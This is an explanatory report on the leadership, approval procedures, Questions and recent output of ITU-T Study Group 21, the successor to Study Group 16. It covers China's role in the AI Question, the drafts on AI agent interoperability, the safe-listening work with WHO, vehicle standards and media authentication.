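# Leadership, Questions and industry participation in ITU-T Study Group 16 and its successor, Study Group 21

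## What Study Group 16 was and how its successor works

Study Group 16 (SG16) wrote the multimedia standards of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, until the end of 2024. ITU's 2024 standards assembly merged it with Study Group 9 (SG9), which handled broadband cable and television, to form Study Group 21 (SG21). SG21 continues the work of both groups, and SG16's last chair, Noah Luo of Huawei, leads it.

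Both groups belong to ITU-T, the standardization sector of the International Telecommunication Union. A study group is a standing committee that writes standards in one field. ITU-T calls its standards Recommendations, and they are voluntary unless a country writes them into law. Each study group divides its field into Questions, which are defined areas of study with their own experts. Q5/21, for example, is Question 5 of SG21. Each working party oversees several Questions.

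The World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly (WTSA) meets every four years to set up the study groups, assign their Questions and appoint their chairs and vice-chairs. Between assemblies, the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group (TSAG) reviews the study groups' priorities and progress. A permanent secretariat, the Telecommunication Standardization Bureau, supports the meetings, and its Director handles the formal steps of approval.

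SG21's mandate, which ITU (2025) reprinted in the group's first report to TSAG, covers topics from video coding and accessibility to digital health, vehicles and the metaverse. It lists AI as one of several technologies that can "enhance multimedia applications and services", so on paper the group has no general brief to standardize AI.

### Who may take part

ITU-T's members include governments, companies and universities. ITU's *New global agreements on AI, metaverse and sustainability* (2024), the closing announcement of the 2024 assembly, puts the membership at 194 Member States and over 1,000 companies, universities and other organizations. Companies can join the whole sector as Sector Members or a single study group as Associates. Universities and research institutes can join as Academia.

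Member States and the other bodies registered with a study group can all send experts and submit documents. Chairs may also invite outside experts. Under WTSA Resolution 1, the rules of procedure that ITU (2022) published, these guests may present material and join the discussion but take no part in decisions. (The 2022 rules still apply: ITU's *Proceedings of the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly* (2024) carry them over unrevised.)

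Membership categories matter more once a draft comes up for approval. ITU-T has two approval routes. On the faster one, according to ITU's *Alternative Approval Process (AAP)* page, Member States and Sector Members take part in every phase, while Associates may only comment during a final review period. The page gives Academia no role. On the slower route, only governments decide whether to approve the draft.

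### From a proposal to a finished draft

A standard begins as a contribution, the ITU-T term for a document that a member submits to a meeting. If the group agrees to work on a proposed standard, the proposal becomes a work item, listed in the group's searchable work programme with a provisional code name, a scope, an editor and a target date. For example, F.AAI was the code name in Q5/21 for a standard on how AI agents can work with one another.

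Recommendation A.1 governs these steps. The current edition (ITU, 2019) remains in force, but TSAG has a revision close to approval. The revision deals with how many members must back a new item and whether they may all come from one country, which directly affects who can start work in SG21.

The 2019 edition of Rec. ITU-T A.1 has no rule on supporting members, according to *Proposal for the revised text of Rec. ITU-T A.1* (2024), a joint paper by the operator China Telecom and China's industry ministry, MIIT. The working draft at that time required supporters from at least two different countries. China Telecom and MIIT wanted to require "at least two ITU-T members" from any country instead, and reported that Russia agreed. They argued that a stricter test would burden contributors unduly, because support is only a precondition and the decision to start work still depends on consensus in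 the meeting.

The draft that ITU (2026) put before TSAG in January 2026 requires support from at least two different members, which is in substance the wording they asked for. Under the country rule, two companies from China, or two from the United States, would need a foreign partner before they could propose a work item. Under the member rule, they would need only each other's support and no sustained objection at the meeting. Governments can still reopen the point. In ITU's *TSB Circular 131* (2026), the consultation letter on the revision, the Director suggests that they consider TSAG's discussions on the number of supporters. Their replies are due by 20 January 2027, and TSAG plans to decide at its meeting of 1–5 February.

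Once a work item exists, an editor drafts and maintains its text. The rapporteur, sometimes helped by associate rapporteurs, chairs the work on the Question and is responsible for the quality of the draft. New or heavily revised text should normally be based on written contributions from members, so a company that wants a clause changed submits a written proposal. Much of this work happens between the large meetings, by correspondence and in smaller meetings of the Question's experts. Whoever chairs each meeting must ask whether anyone knows of patents or other intellectual property that users of the standard would need, and the meeting report must record the answers.

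ITU requires chairs, rapporteurs and editors to be impartial. It also expects chairs and vice-chairs to have the support of their government or company for the whole four-year term, which in effect limits these posts to people whose employers will give them the time.

Some work items never become standards. Rapporteurs do not have to produce one if their study shows no clear need for it, and the group can drop stalled items. SG21 discontinued ten items at its first meeting and eight in July 2026, including a planned standard on AI-generated text.

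When a draft looks finished, the rapporteur submits it to the working party or the full study group, which reviews it and decides whether it is mature enough for approval. F.AAI reached that point in July 2026, when SG21 numbered it F.748.93 and put it into the faster approval process.

### The two approval routes

That route is the alternative approval process (AAP). The study group or working party "consents" the draft, which only starts the approval process. The Director then announces a four-week "last call". Under the text of Recommendation A.8 that ITU circulated to TSAG in 2022, Member States and Sector Members may comment on the draft or object to it during this period. Comments can lead to a further round, called comment resolution, which produces an amended draft. ITU (2024) has since reissued A.8 without changing the process.

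The AAP is meant to speed up the approval of Recommendations. Until 1988, ITU-T approved them only at the end of each four-year study period, according to Lightwave's *ITU-T accelerates standards process*. Reforms cut the typical wait to nine months by the late 1990s. The assembly of October 2000 then created the AAP, which can take a draft from consent to approval in as little as ten weeks.

The traditional approval process (TAP) is slower and gives governments the last word. It runs as follows:

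1. The study group or working party "determines" that the draft is mature, and the chair asks the Director to start the procedure.
2. The Director announces the plan to all members at least three months before the meeting that will decide, and asks Member States whether the group may consider the text for approval. The text itself must go out in the official languages at least one month ahead.
3. The consultation closes seven working days before the meeting. The draft goes forward if at least 70 per cent of the replies support it. Only explicit answers count, and if no government replies at all, the draft also goes forward.
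4. At the meeting, Member State delegations must approve the text unopposed.

At the last step, a single government can block a draft that nearly every other government supported in the consultation. A delegation with milder doubts can abstain, attach a reservation to the text or ask for up to four more weeks to decide.

By default, ITU reserves the traditional approval process (TAP) for Recommendations with policy or regulatory implications, such as those on tariffs or numbering plans, and for those whose scope is in doubt. Other drafts follow the alternative approval process (AAP). The Member States and Sector Members at a meeting can switch a draft from one process to the other by consensus, but not after they have determined it. Recommendations approved under either process have the same status.

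SG21 uses the AAP for nearly all its drafts. ITU (2025) lists 43 consented drafts and 2 determined ones for January 2025, and ITU (2026) lists 46 and 4 for July 2026. Most of the group's AI standards therefore go through the process in which companies participate from start to finish.

It is harder to tell why particular drafts went through TAP instead. Both of those determined in January 2025 dealt with generative AI, and several later TAP texts concern electricity grids, where regulation or the limits of a multimedia group's remit might well raise doubts. But this is an inference from titles, and the pattern has exceptions. In January 2025 SG21 also consented a standard on blockchain-style ledgers for smart-grid demand response.

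The choice greatly affects how long approval takes. SG21 has held its full meetings about nine months apart, so a determined draft may wait most of a year for a decision unless the chair calls a short extra session. A consented draft can become a standard long before the group next meets.

### The merger

TSAG started the consolidation of SG9 and SG16 in January 2024. The secretariat and the two chairs then led virtual meetings to prepare it. WTSA-24, the assembly held in New Delhi from 15 to 24 October 2024, approved the plan. According to ITU's report to its development advisers, the assembly also approved updated mandates for ITU-T's ten current study groups, including SG21. SG21's first meeting, held in Geneva on 13–24 January 2025, completed the process.

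ITU calls the method a "concatenation approach", meant to bring the two communities together at first while preserving their work. Nine SG9 Questions became Q14/21 to Q22/21 and form their own working party, while most Questions in the other three working parties came from SG16. Each group had a Question on accessibility and one on coordination, and these were the ones combined.

Some Questions changed number in the move to Study Group 21, which matters when tracing older documents. Digital health was Q28/16 and is now Q2/21, and vehicular multimedia was Q27/16 and is now Q10/21. AI-enabled multimedia is still Question 5, but its designation changed from Q5/16 to Q5/21.

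This structure may change. At its first meeting, SG21 set up an ad hoc group, chaired by Luo, to look for a better arrangement of the Questions within two years, before the next assembly in 2028.

### Size and pace

The first meeting drew 499 participants from 39 countries, and the July 2026 meeting drew 509 from 35. Delegates could join either meeting remotely instead of travelling to Geneva.

The group agreed to start 67 new work items in January 2025 and 63 in July 2026. Of the January 2025 items, 61 were draft Recommendations and 6 were informative documents, which set no requirements. ITU's totals vary widely between working parties.

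| Working party | Questions (January 2025) | New work items, January 2025 | New work items, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WP1: Integrated broadband and cable television | 14–22 | 4 | 8 |
| WP2: Multimedia digital services and human aspects | 1–4 | 14 | 12 |
| WP3: Media authenticity, processing and AI-enabled applications | 5–7 | 26 | 22 |
| WP4: Multimedia infrastructure, including the metaverse | 8–13 | 23 | 21 |
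| Total | | 67 | 63 |

Working Party 3 has only three Questions, yet it opened more than a third of the new work items at each meeting. Working Party 1, which is the old SG9 under a new name, has nine Questions and opened 12 of the 130 new items across the two meetings. Judging by new projects alone, SG21 looks much more like SG16 than like a merger of equals. A new work item is only a plan, though, and the count gives equal weight to a short technical framework and a major video standard.

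ITU's *SG21* home page lists the next full meeting for 19–30 April 2027 in Geneva. Working Parties 1, 2 and 4 meet there earlier, on 14–17 December 2026. Such sessions can consent or determine drafts, so work on digital health and vehicles can move forward before April. Working Party 3, which handles the main AI Question, is not on the December schedule.

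## What the official lists of officers show

SG21 has officers at three levels: a chair and 11 vice-chairs for the whole group, chairs and vice-chairs for the working parties, and rapporteurs for the Questions. ITU publishes lists of the officers at the first two levels, with their employers and countries. Only members with an ITU account can see the full list of rapporteurs, so outsiders have to compile one from other documents.

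### Noah Luo's career

Luo joined Huawei in 1998, according to a biography that ITU published while he chaired SG16. From 2013 to 2019 he worked in Europe, managing a team meant to establish Huawei's leadership in standards there. The biography lists him as president of Huawei's Industry Standards Department, in charge of the company's standards work worldwide. ITU expects him to be impartial in the chair, but his employer pays him to advance its position in standards. Other officers who work for companies face a similar tension, though probably few have run their employer's whole standards operation.

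Luo was a vice-chair of SG16 from 2008 until he became chair in 2016, according to ITU's *Programme Committee*, a page of biographies for an ITU event. He succeeded Yushi Naito of Mitsubishi Electric. ITU's *SG16 Management Team*, which covers 2013–2016, lists Luo as one of eight vice-chairs under Naito. Luo was also vice-chair of a working party under Paul Jones of Cisco at that time.

Luo moved directly from chairing SG16 to chairing SG21, so 2025–2028 is his third consecutive study period as chair of a multimedia group. Formally, however, SG21 is a new group and this is his first term there. The lists alone do not show whether ITU counts his years at SG16 towards any limit on terms of office.

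### What the chair can and cannot do

Luo chairs the plenary meetings, where the full study group takes its decisions. Many of these decisions depend on consensus, and the chair initially judges whether the group has reached it. The public summaries record what SG21 agreed, but not who objected or how hard the agreement was to reach, so outsiders cannot use them to check how he makes these judgements.

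He also helps decide what the members are asked to agree to. ITU reports that in January 2025 the management team proposed the working-party structure and the meeting endorsed it with one change, adding the word "authenticity" to the title of Working Party 3. Rapporteurs seem to be appointed in much the same way. ITU's document register lists the management team as the source of the *List of SG21 Rapporteurs and Associate Rapporteurs* (2024), and the chair as the source of the *List of Rapporteurs and Associate Rapporteurs* (2025). The study group still has to agree to each list, but it starts from names the leadership has proposed.

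At SG21's first meeting, Luo took charge of the review of its Questions. By July 2026 the review had produced three mergers, all between cable and television Questions inherited from SG9. It had not changed the boundaries of the old SG16 Questions, including the main Question on AI.

The chair's authority is limited. WTSA appoints his vice-chairs, and he cannot approve a standard alone. When SG21 agreed to revise the texts of Q6/21 and Q9/21, it had to invite comments from TSAG.

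### One vice-chair per country

The top of the group looked like this in July 2026, according to ITU:

| Post | Name | Organization | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Noah Luo | Huawei | China |
| Vice-chair | Vincent Affleck | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | United Kingdom |
| Vice-chair | Avinash Agarwal | Ministry of Communications | India |
| Vice-chair | Roberto Hirayama | ANATEL (telecom regulator) | Brazil |
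| Vice-chair | Shin-Gak Kang | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) | Republic of Korea |
| Vice-chair | Kei Kawamura | KDDI | Japan |
| Vice-chair | Lukasz Litwic | Ericsson | Sweden |
| Vice-chair | Joseph Onaya | Communications Authority of Kenya | Kenya |
| Vice-chair | Mehmet Özdem | Türk Telekom | Türkiye |
| Vice-chair | Sarra Rebhi | National Tunisian Broadcasting Office | Tunisia |
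| Vice-chair | Justin Ridge | Nokia | United States |
| Vice-chair | Sirojiddin Usmanov | Ministry of Digital Technologies | Uzbekistan |

The 12 officers come from 12 countries, and Luo is the only one from a Chinese organization. Five of the vice-chairs work for ministries or regulators and four for companies.

The country and organization listed for an officer may show the member that put that person forward, the place where that person works, or both. For example, ITU lists Nokia's Ridge under the United States, although Nokia is a Finnish company. Rebhi appears with the broadcasting office in the meeting summaries and with Tunisia's communications ministry in ITU's online list of the management team.

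Only one name has changed since January 2025. Hirayama replaced Andrey Perez, who also came from ANATEL, the Brazilian regulator. This suggests that the seat belongs in practice to ANATEL.

SG16 spread its top posts in the same way a decade earlier. In 2013–2016 its chair and eight vice-chairs came from nine countries: Japan, Lebanon, Egypt, Uzbekistan, the Republic of Korea, the United States, Germany, China and South Africa. Luo held China's one place, so his promotion to chair did not give China a second officer. Japan lost the chair, but Hideki Yamamoto of the electronics company OKI served as a vice-chair under Luo.

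The list of vice-chairs is a poor guide to who does the work because the posts are spread so evenly. A country that sends dozens of experts has one vice-chair, just like a country that sends two experts.

### The working parties

The spread narrows sharply one level down. Ten people hold the working-party posts:

| Working party | Chair or co-chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| WP1: Cable and television | Kei Kawamura (KDDI, Japan) | Avinash Agarwal (Ministry of Communications, India); Feng Ouyang (ABS, China) |
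| WP2: Digital services and human aspects | Hideki Yamamoto (OKI, Japan) | Miran Choi (ETRI, Korea); Kai Wei (CAICT, China) |
| WP3: Media authenticity, processing and AI | Justin Ridge (Nokia, United States); Yuan Zhang (China Telecom, China) | None |
| WP4: Multimedia infrastructure | Shin-Gak Kang (ETRI, Korea); Hideo Imanaka (NICT, Japan) | None |

CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is a research institute under China's industry ministry, MIIT. ABS is China's Academy of Broadcasting Science, and NICT is Japan's national institute for communications research. The online management list places Ouyang under MIIT rather than CAICT. It is unclear which of the two he represents, but he counts as Chinese either way.

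Japan and China each have three of the 10 working-party posts, Korea has two, and India and the United States have one each. Seven of the study group's 11 vice-chairs have no working-party post, including those from the United Kingdom, Sweden, Brazil and Kenya.

China's position has improved since 2013–2016, when SG16 had five such posts and Luo's vice-chairmanship was the only Chinese one. The change from one in five to three in ten is modest and based on small numbers, and SG21 also took over SG9's field. The co-chairmanship of Working Party 3 matters more, because that working party oversees the main AI Question.

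These posts carry responsibility between plenaries. According to ITU (2026), the chairs of Working Parties 1, 2 and 4 ran sessions in Geneva in March 2026, mainly to consent drafts. Working Party 3 plans a one-day meeting in Brisbane in the week of 18–22 January 2027, with Ridge and Zhang as its contacts. It can consent drafts from the AI Question there and approve new work items, so work on AI standards can also advance before the April plenary.

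### Who leads the Questions

Rapporteurs are the officers most closely involved in drafting. ITU's public work programme has a page for each Question, and several of these pages list the officers. The July 2026 summary adds the latest appointments and gives contacts, often the rapporteurs, for the smaller meetings planned for each Question. Where ITU does not state a contact's employer, the work address usually identifies it.

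| Question | Subject | Name | Organization | Role confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | Accessibility | Avinash Agarwal | Ministry of Communications, India | Contact |
| Q2 | Digital health | Masahito Kawamori | University of Tokyo, Japan | Rapporteur |
| Q3 | Digital culture | Hong Chen | Not given | Contact |
| Q4 | Human factors | Miran Choi | ETRI, Korea | Contact |
| Q5 | AI-enabled multimedia | Yuntao Wang | CAICT, China | Rapporteur |
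| Q6 | Video, image and audio coding | Gary Sullivan | Dolby, United States | Rapporteur |
| Q7 | Intelligent visual systems | Yuan Zhang | China Telecom, China | Contact |
| Q8 | Immersive live experience | Hideo Imanaka | NICT, Japan | Contact |
| Q9 | Multimedia frameworks, metaverse | Miaoqiong Wang | CAICT, China | Rapporteur |
| Q10 | Vehicles | Hongki Cha | ETRI, Korea | Rapporteur |
| Q12 | Distributed ledgers | Kai Wei | CAICT, China | Contact |
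| Q13 | Streaming and content delivery | Chuanyang Miao | ZTE, China | Contact |
| Q14 | Cable television in developing countries | Tatsuo Shibata | Not given | Rapporteur |
| Q15 and Q16 | Cable software and terminals | Xin Zhang | Skyworth, China | Contact |
| Q17 and Q21 | Cable and television transmission | TaeKyoon Kim | ETRI, Korea | Contact |
| Q18 and Q19 | Cable services and platforms | Yanhua Niu | ABS, China | Contact |
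| Q20 | AI functions for cable networks | Feng Ouyang | ABS, China | Contact |
| Q22 | Content protection | Han-seung Koo | ETRI, Korea | Contact |

(ITU planned no smaller meeting for Q11 and so gave no contact. Rebhi chaired the July 2026 sessions of Q0, which handles coordination.)

A contact is not always the rapporteur. The first contact is the rapporteur for four of the six Questions with a confirmed rapporteur (Q2, Q5, Q6 and Q10). For Q9, the contact is Wook Hyun of ETRI, whom ITU's *Multimedia framework, applications and services, and related metaverse aspects* lists as associate rapporteur under Miaoqiong Wang. For Q14, it is Kawamura, who filled in until Shibata's appointment. Some of the other 12 people named may therefore not be rapporteurs.

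There is further evidence for two of them. Yuan Zhang led the SG16 version of Q7 in 2022–2024, according to ITU's *Intelligent visual systems and services*, and Wei was rapporteur of the SG16 Question that became Q12.

Taken at face value, the lists show people from Chinese organizations leading or speaking for eight of these 18 Questions or merged pairs. Only two of the eight are confirmed rapporteurs, so "many" fairly describes China's share, but "most" would go too far. The best represented single organization is ETRI, a Korean institute, with someone listed for four Questions or merged pairs, ahead of CAICT with three.

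### AI and video coding

Chinese leadership is clearest in the AI Question, Q5/21. ITU's *AI-enabled multimedia applications* lists Qing Liu and Yuwei Wang as associate rapporteurs under Yuntao Wang. Their work addresses are at China Telecom and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology, so all three officers come from Chinese organizations. ITU's *Artificial intelligence-enabled multimedia applications* shows the same three in the same posts in SG16 in 2022–2024, so the merger did not change the Question's leadership. Yuntao Wang was already rapporteur in the 2017–2020 period. Q20/21, the other Question with AI in its title, also has a Chinese contact.

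Video coding, in the same working party as Q5/21, has had a different kind of leadership for much longer. ITU's *Visual coding* lists Sullivan as rapporteur in 2005–2008, with Thomas Wiegand as his associate. Both still serve in ITU's *Visual, audio and signal coding* Question, now with Yan Ye as a second associate. Wiegand works at Fraunhofer HHI, a German research institute.

Sullivan (2025) also signs *SC 29 Business Plan 2025* as chair of SC 29, the partner committee at the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. He therefore holds a senior post on both sides of the Joint Video Experts Team (JVET), which writes video coding standards for ITU-T and ISO/IEC together. About 400 people took part in JVET's work around January 2025, nearly as many as attended SG21's own meeting that month. Counting Questions by nationality gives Q6 the same weight as a small cable Question, so it understates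 how much of the group's activity an expert from an American company helps to run.

### From office to influence

A rapporteur has considerable influence over a text, especially when the associate rapporteurs come from the same country. But members submit the proposals, and an organization that submits many is also likely to have people with the time and knowledge to lead. Chinese leadership of Q5/21 could therefore be as much a result of Chinese activity there as a cause of it.

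The Question on vehicles shows how loosely a rapporteur's country can be connected to where a Question meets. Yamamoto, from a Japanese company, led it in SG16 and then in SG21 until he stepped down in July 2026. The meeting thanked him for making it one of SG21's most active Questions, and his associate rapporteur, Cha, from a Korean institute, took over. Neither rapporteur was Chinese, yet SG21 planned meetings of the Question in China for mid-2025 and in Beijing for October 2026.

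## What the Question texts and meeting results show

Each Question has a text that sets out what its experts should study. After each meeting, ITU publishes a summary of what they finished, started and dropped. Together these documents show where SG21 does its AI work and what kind of standards it produces.

### How the Questions fit together

The Questions on AI-enabled multimedia, digital health and vehicles are in three different working parties. AI-enabled multimedia is in Working Party 3, with video coding and intelligent visual systems. Digital health is in Working Party 2, with accessibility and digital culture. Vehicles are in Working Party 4, which treats them as infrastructure alongside the metaverse, distributed ledgers and streaming. Working Party 1 has only cable and television Questions.

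The table shows the old and new numbers of the three Questions and the results ITU reported for January 2025 (ITU, 2025) and July 2026 (ITU, 2026). A "finished" draft is one that SG21 consented or determined.

| Subject | SG16 number | SG21 number | Working party | Finished drafts, January 2025 | Finished drafts, July 2026 | New work items, January 2025 | New work items, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
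| AI-enabled multimedia | Q5/16 | Q5/21 | 3 | 18 | 12 | 19 | 10 |
| Digital health | Q28/16 | Q2/21 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Vehicular multimedia | Q27/16 | Q10/21 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Some AI standards come from outside Working Party 3. In March 2026, Working Party 4 consented F.749.21, a framework for using generative AI in vehicles with cloud support (ITU, 2026).

In July 2026 SG21 simplified Working Party 1 by merging Q15 with Q16 (cable software and terminals), Q17 with Q21 (transmission) and Q18 with Q19 (services and platforms). The mergers partly confirmed existing practice, since Q15 and Q16 were already meeting jointly and Q18 had no active work items. Q11, on conferencing systems and gateways, remains a separate Question, although it did not meet in July because it had received no contributions.

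### What the AI Question covers

Much of the case for Q5/21 rests on data. If companies label images and video in incompatible ways, its text argues, one company cannot use what another has collected. The tasks that ITU lists go much further than labelling, however. The experts are to:

- define AI as it relates to multimedia and collect use cases, including ones that help people with disabilities;
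- identify what the collection, labelling, control and delivery of data require;
- identify requirements, frameworks and architectures for AI systems and platforms;
- identify multimedia-related AI applications in industries such as manufacturing and energy;
- identify what methods for measuring the performance of AI applications require;
- maintain the Question's existing standards.

Q5/21 may study the techniques behind AI-generated content, but creating, inspecting and regulating that content are outside its scope. This distinction is not very sharp in practice, since in July 2026 SG21 agreed a technical report from Q5/21 on using AI to mitigate misinformation and disinformation, which is at least close to inspecting content.

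An older SG16 text of the Question, which ITU still has online, named video surveillance, content screening and face recognition as examples. The current text drops all three and adds the tasks on AI platforms and on industry. The list of standards to maintain has grown from one to 13. Dropping the examples does not prohibit work on them, since the lists in both texts are explicitly open-ended. Surveillance also falls under Q7/21.

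### What the AI Question produces

In January 2025, Q5/21 experts proposed 16 drafts for consent and 2 for determination, and started 19 work items. In July 2026, they finished 12 drafts, 11 for consent and 1 for determination. They also put forward 3 earlier drafts for final approval and started 10 new work items.

Q5/21 supplied 16 of the 43 drafts that SG21 consented in January 2025 and 11 of the 46 in July 2026, more than any other Question both times. Its drop from 16 to 11 is weak evidence of a slowdown, because Working Party 3 had also met on 1 May 2026, mainly to consent and determine drafts that were ready by then (ITU, 2026).

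The subjects vary widely. The January 2025 drafts included benchmarks for foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks), tests for AI agents and an interface for "digital humans". The July 2026 drafts included household robots, the training of vision models and federated machine learning, in which several parties train a model without pooling their data. The three drafts put forward for approval in July covered power grid maintenance, robots that inspect transport tunnels, and sound analysis for electrical equipment. Some titles stretch the idea of multimedia. For example, F.748.45 deals with AI-based "code generation in multimedia applications", wording that seems chosen mainly to fit the group's remit.

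Most of these documents are fairly high-level, judging by their titles. Nine of the 11 drafts consented in July 2026 have "requirements" or "framework" in the title, and none has "protocol", which appeared in the titles of two January 2025 drafts. A protocol specifies how systems exchange data, so engineers can test whether two products work together. A framework usually describes the parts a system should have, and the makers of many products could plausibly claim to follow it.

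This makes it harder to fill the main gap in the output figures, which is that they don't show whether anyone uses the standards. A list of consented drafts shows only that delegates considered the texts mature, not whether a manufacturer has built a product to one of them, a grid operator has put one in a tender or a government has written one into law. Conformance tests, procurement documents and statements from companies that implement the standards would be much better evidence of use.

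Q5/21 experts have launched ITU-T Recommendation Reviewer, a free, open-source tool that uses AI to check drafts against ITU-T's editorial rules and propose corrections. It may soon help Q5/21 finish drafts faster, but it does not assess whether there is demand for a standard.

### An example: F.748.93 on AI agents

F.748.93, formerly F.AAI, is titled "Framework and Requirements for AI Agent Interoperability". AI agents are systems that carry out tasks in several steps, often using other software. With interoperability, one developer's agent could hand over part of a task to another's.

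The meeting summary gives the draft's title and status but not its individual requirements. The title suggests that the draft describes the functions agents need to cooperate and leaves the exact messages between them to other specifications.

When an ITU-T standard requires readers to follow an outside organization's document, the experts must usually justify the reference under Recommendation A.5. The summary's entry for this justification in F.748.93 is "N/A", so the draft apparently does not require anyone to use an agent protocol published by an AI company or industry consortium. The same is true of every draft Q5/21 finished in July 2026, whereas 4 of the 16 drafts it consented in January 2025 included such a justification. A standard can still mention outside protocols as background, but if this one does not build on them, developers who already use them have less reason to adopt it.

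More detailed work sometimes follows a general text. At the same July meeting, SG21 determined F.748.92, which sets requirements for software libraries that let distributed AI systems communicate, and began work on a programming interface for those libraries. The companion project for agents is a technical report on agent infrastructure. It may help developers plan their systems, but it will not define the missing messages because a technical report sets no requirements.

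### Digital health and the World Health Organization

Q2/21 has a much clearer outside partner, the World Health Organization (WHO). According to ITU's *Multimedia framework for digital health applications*, the experts are to continue working with WHO, especially on its "make listening safe" initiative. The text lists AI among several new areas to consider, along with genomics, video games and virtual reality.

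Safe listening means protecting people's hearing from loud sound on headphones and other devices. The basic standard, H.870, gives guidelines for safe-listening devices and systems. The experts are now drafting H.SL-AD, on how to accurately measure the dose of sound a listener receives. In January 2025 someone told the rapporteur about a US patent, on a headset with a noise dosimeter, that might apply to the draft. By March 2026 the Q2/21 experts had written to the Bluetooth industry group about dosimetry.

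In July 2026 SG21 also agreed a revised paper on testing whether gaming devices and software comply with H.872, the safe-listening standard for video games. This is closer to practical use than anything in the Q5/21 results, because manufacturers can use it to check their products against the standard. The paper does not list products that have passed.

Q2/21 and WHO are applying the same approach to screens. In January 2025 they opened a work item on safe-viewing systems and devices, modelled on H.870. In March 2026 Working Party 2 asked technical committees at ISO and IEC to collaborate, and in July SG21 added a planning and situation analysis, with two WHO staff as editors. The project is at an early stage, and SG21 has not yet consented a safe-viewing standard.

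The other health drafts are more like those of Q5/21. They include platforms for managing medical equipment, which ITU (2025) lists among the drafts consented in July 2025, and systems for building a "digital health portrait". New items from July 2026 include AI-assisted wheelchairs and AI-enabled platforms for preventive health.

A finished text should not count as a standard until it is approved. In October 2025, SG21 determined H.862.9, a draft on access permissions for health data, along with two Q5/21 drafts on AI. The AI drafts were approved in July 2026, but H.862.9 was not. Its experts were still revising it and planned another meeting on it for the end of August.

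WHO was also ITU's partner in the best-known earlier work on medical AI, the Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health, which SG16 created in 2018. A focus group is a temporary group, open to non-members, that prepares material for a parent study group. According to ITU's terms of reference for the group, SG16 was chosen as parent because of the overlap with imaging and e-health and the need for WHO and ITU to work together. In 2023 the two agencies and the World Intellectual Property Organization launched the Global Initiative on AI for Health to continue the work. The current Q2/21 text does not mention the focus group or include any task to turn its reports into standards, so the group's work probably continues more through that initiative than through SG21.

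### Vehicles

Q10/21 starts from the vehicle gateway, which ITU's *SG21 activities related to ITS* describes as a device that lets objects inside a vehicle communicate in real time with objects outside, such as roadside stations and cloud servers. The gateway also keeps services running as the vehicle moves between networks. With common interfaces, any consumer device could in principle plug into any vehicle.

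ITU's Question text, *Vehicular multimedia communications, systems, networks, and applications*, also covers entertainment, road safety, automated driving and the evaluation of AI that performs driving tasks. It extends to civilian drones, ships and spacecraft. In July 2026, SG21 agreed an overview of a service platform for flying cars.

Work on voice assistants and driver monitoring has moved quickly. In July 2025 Working Party 4 started an item on AI voice assistants in cars and another on systems that detect driver distraction. SG21 consented both drafts a year later, as F.749.24 and F.749.25. In between, Working Party 4 consented F.746.25, on voice interaction with in-vehicle systems.

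The distraction standard overlaps with a field where other UN bodies have more power. When Working Party 4 started work on the standard, it informed a group under WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations. Countries can make WP.29's rules binding on carmakers, while an ITU-T standard is voluntary by default, so carmakers will follow the regulation if the two differ.

Q10/21's output rose from no finished standards in January 2025 to five in July 2026. The July summary lists five consented drafts, but its account of the Question mentions six sent for consent. It also describes F.751.35, a distributed-ledger draft from Q12/21, as consented in one place and determined in another. These differences are small, but the lists of drafts are a better basis for counting SG21's output.

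Two focus groups did preparatory work for Q10/21. The group on vehicular multimedia ran from 2018 to 2022. According to StandICT.eu's *Focus Group on Vehicular Multimedia*, the group looked for gaps in existing standards, with an emphasis on combining satellite and ground networks. The group on AI for autonomous and assisted driving ran from 2019 to 2022.

Neither focus group could issue standards itself. Under the earlier Question text, written for SG16, experts had to judge whether both groups' results were mature enough to become Recommendations. The SG21 text repeats that task for the driving group, which had closed more than two years before SG21 first met. A focus group can bring in new people and ideas, but the study group may take longer to process its reports than the focus group took to write them.

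### Where authenticity fits

SG21 has mostly placed media authenticity outside the AI Question, even though AI can now easily fabricate video and sound. At its first meeting, SG21 added the word "authenticity" to the title of Working Party 3, but it did not move any Question as part of that change. An ITU page for delegates still lists the working party as "AI-enabled media processing and applications".

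The same meeting set up an ad hoc group on the authenticity of coded multimedia. Thomas Wiegand of Fraunhofer HHI chaired it, with Xin Kang of Huawei and Iraj Sodagar of Dolby as vice-chairs. The group was to prepare the scope and tasks of a new Question by October 2025, according to its terms of reference, ITU's *SG21 ad hoc group on coded multimedia authenticity (AHG-MMA)* (2025). SG21's July 2026 list of Questions contains no such Question.

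Q6/21, the video coding Question, now includes digital signing, which lets users check whether coded video or audio is intact and authentic. In January 2025, SG21 proposed the revised text that added this work, and TSAG adopted it that May, according to ITU, which has published the text in full.

The creator of a video signs a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the coded data. The viewer's decoder computes the hash again and uses the creator's public key to check that it matches the signature. If someone has altered the data, the check fails. ITU also wants the method to cover combinations of pictures and sound, so that nobody can pass off genuine pictures with a different soundtrack as the original. A valid signature only identifies the source and shows that the data are unchanged, so a video signed by a trusted source may still be AI-generated, and an unsigned video may be genuine.

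In July 2026 SG21 agreed a technical paper on how multimedia authentication should work from production to playback, including in broadcasts, live streams and calls. ITU's *Multimedia authentication framework, workflows and procedures* (2025), the work-programme entry for the paper, lists Dolby and Fraunhofer HHI as supporting members. It also lists bodies to consult, including C2PA, an industry coalition with its own specification for recording where media came from. The paper is informative, so it sets no requirements for broadcasters or platforms.

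Other working parties handle related work. Q9/21 in Working Party 4 is responsible for a draft standard on signing media, ITU's *Framework for authentication of multimedia content*, which Fraunhofer HHI supports. In January 2025 Huawei and China's industry ministry submitted ITU's *Proposed new work item on technical requirements of content authenticity* (2025) to Q22/21, the content protection Question in Working Party 1. The agenda for a Q22/21 meeting planned for that June included an item called J.VAA, probably the same project. A company that wants to influence SG21's authenticity standards may therefore have to follow three Questions in three working parties.

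### Embodied AI

SG21's newest focus group covers embodied AI, which perceives and acts in the physical world, usually through a robot. According to ITU, the group grew out of one of the nine categories used for AI work in Q5/21. Its subjects include training data, world models (a system's internal model of its surroundings) and human-machine interaction. In July 2026, SG21 closed an earlier ad hoc group on embodied AI because the focus group had taken over its purpose.

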